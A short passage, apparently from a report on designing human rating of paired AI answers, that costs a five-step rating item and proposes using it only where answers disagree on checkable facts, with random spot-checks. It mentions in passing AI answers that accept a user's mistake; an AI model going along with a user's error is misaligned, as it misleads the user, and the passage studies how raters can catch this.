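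The redesigned item might take four minutes instead of two, which would raise its cost from 50 pence to £1. If one pair in five contains answers that disagree about something a rater can check, the company could use all five steps only for those pairs, which would raise the average cost to 60 pence. Software could look for these disagreements, but it would miss pairs where both answers accept the user's mistake. To catch those, the company could give a random sample of raters the first step alone and compare their figures with the ones in the answers.
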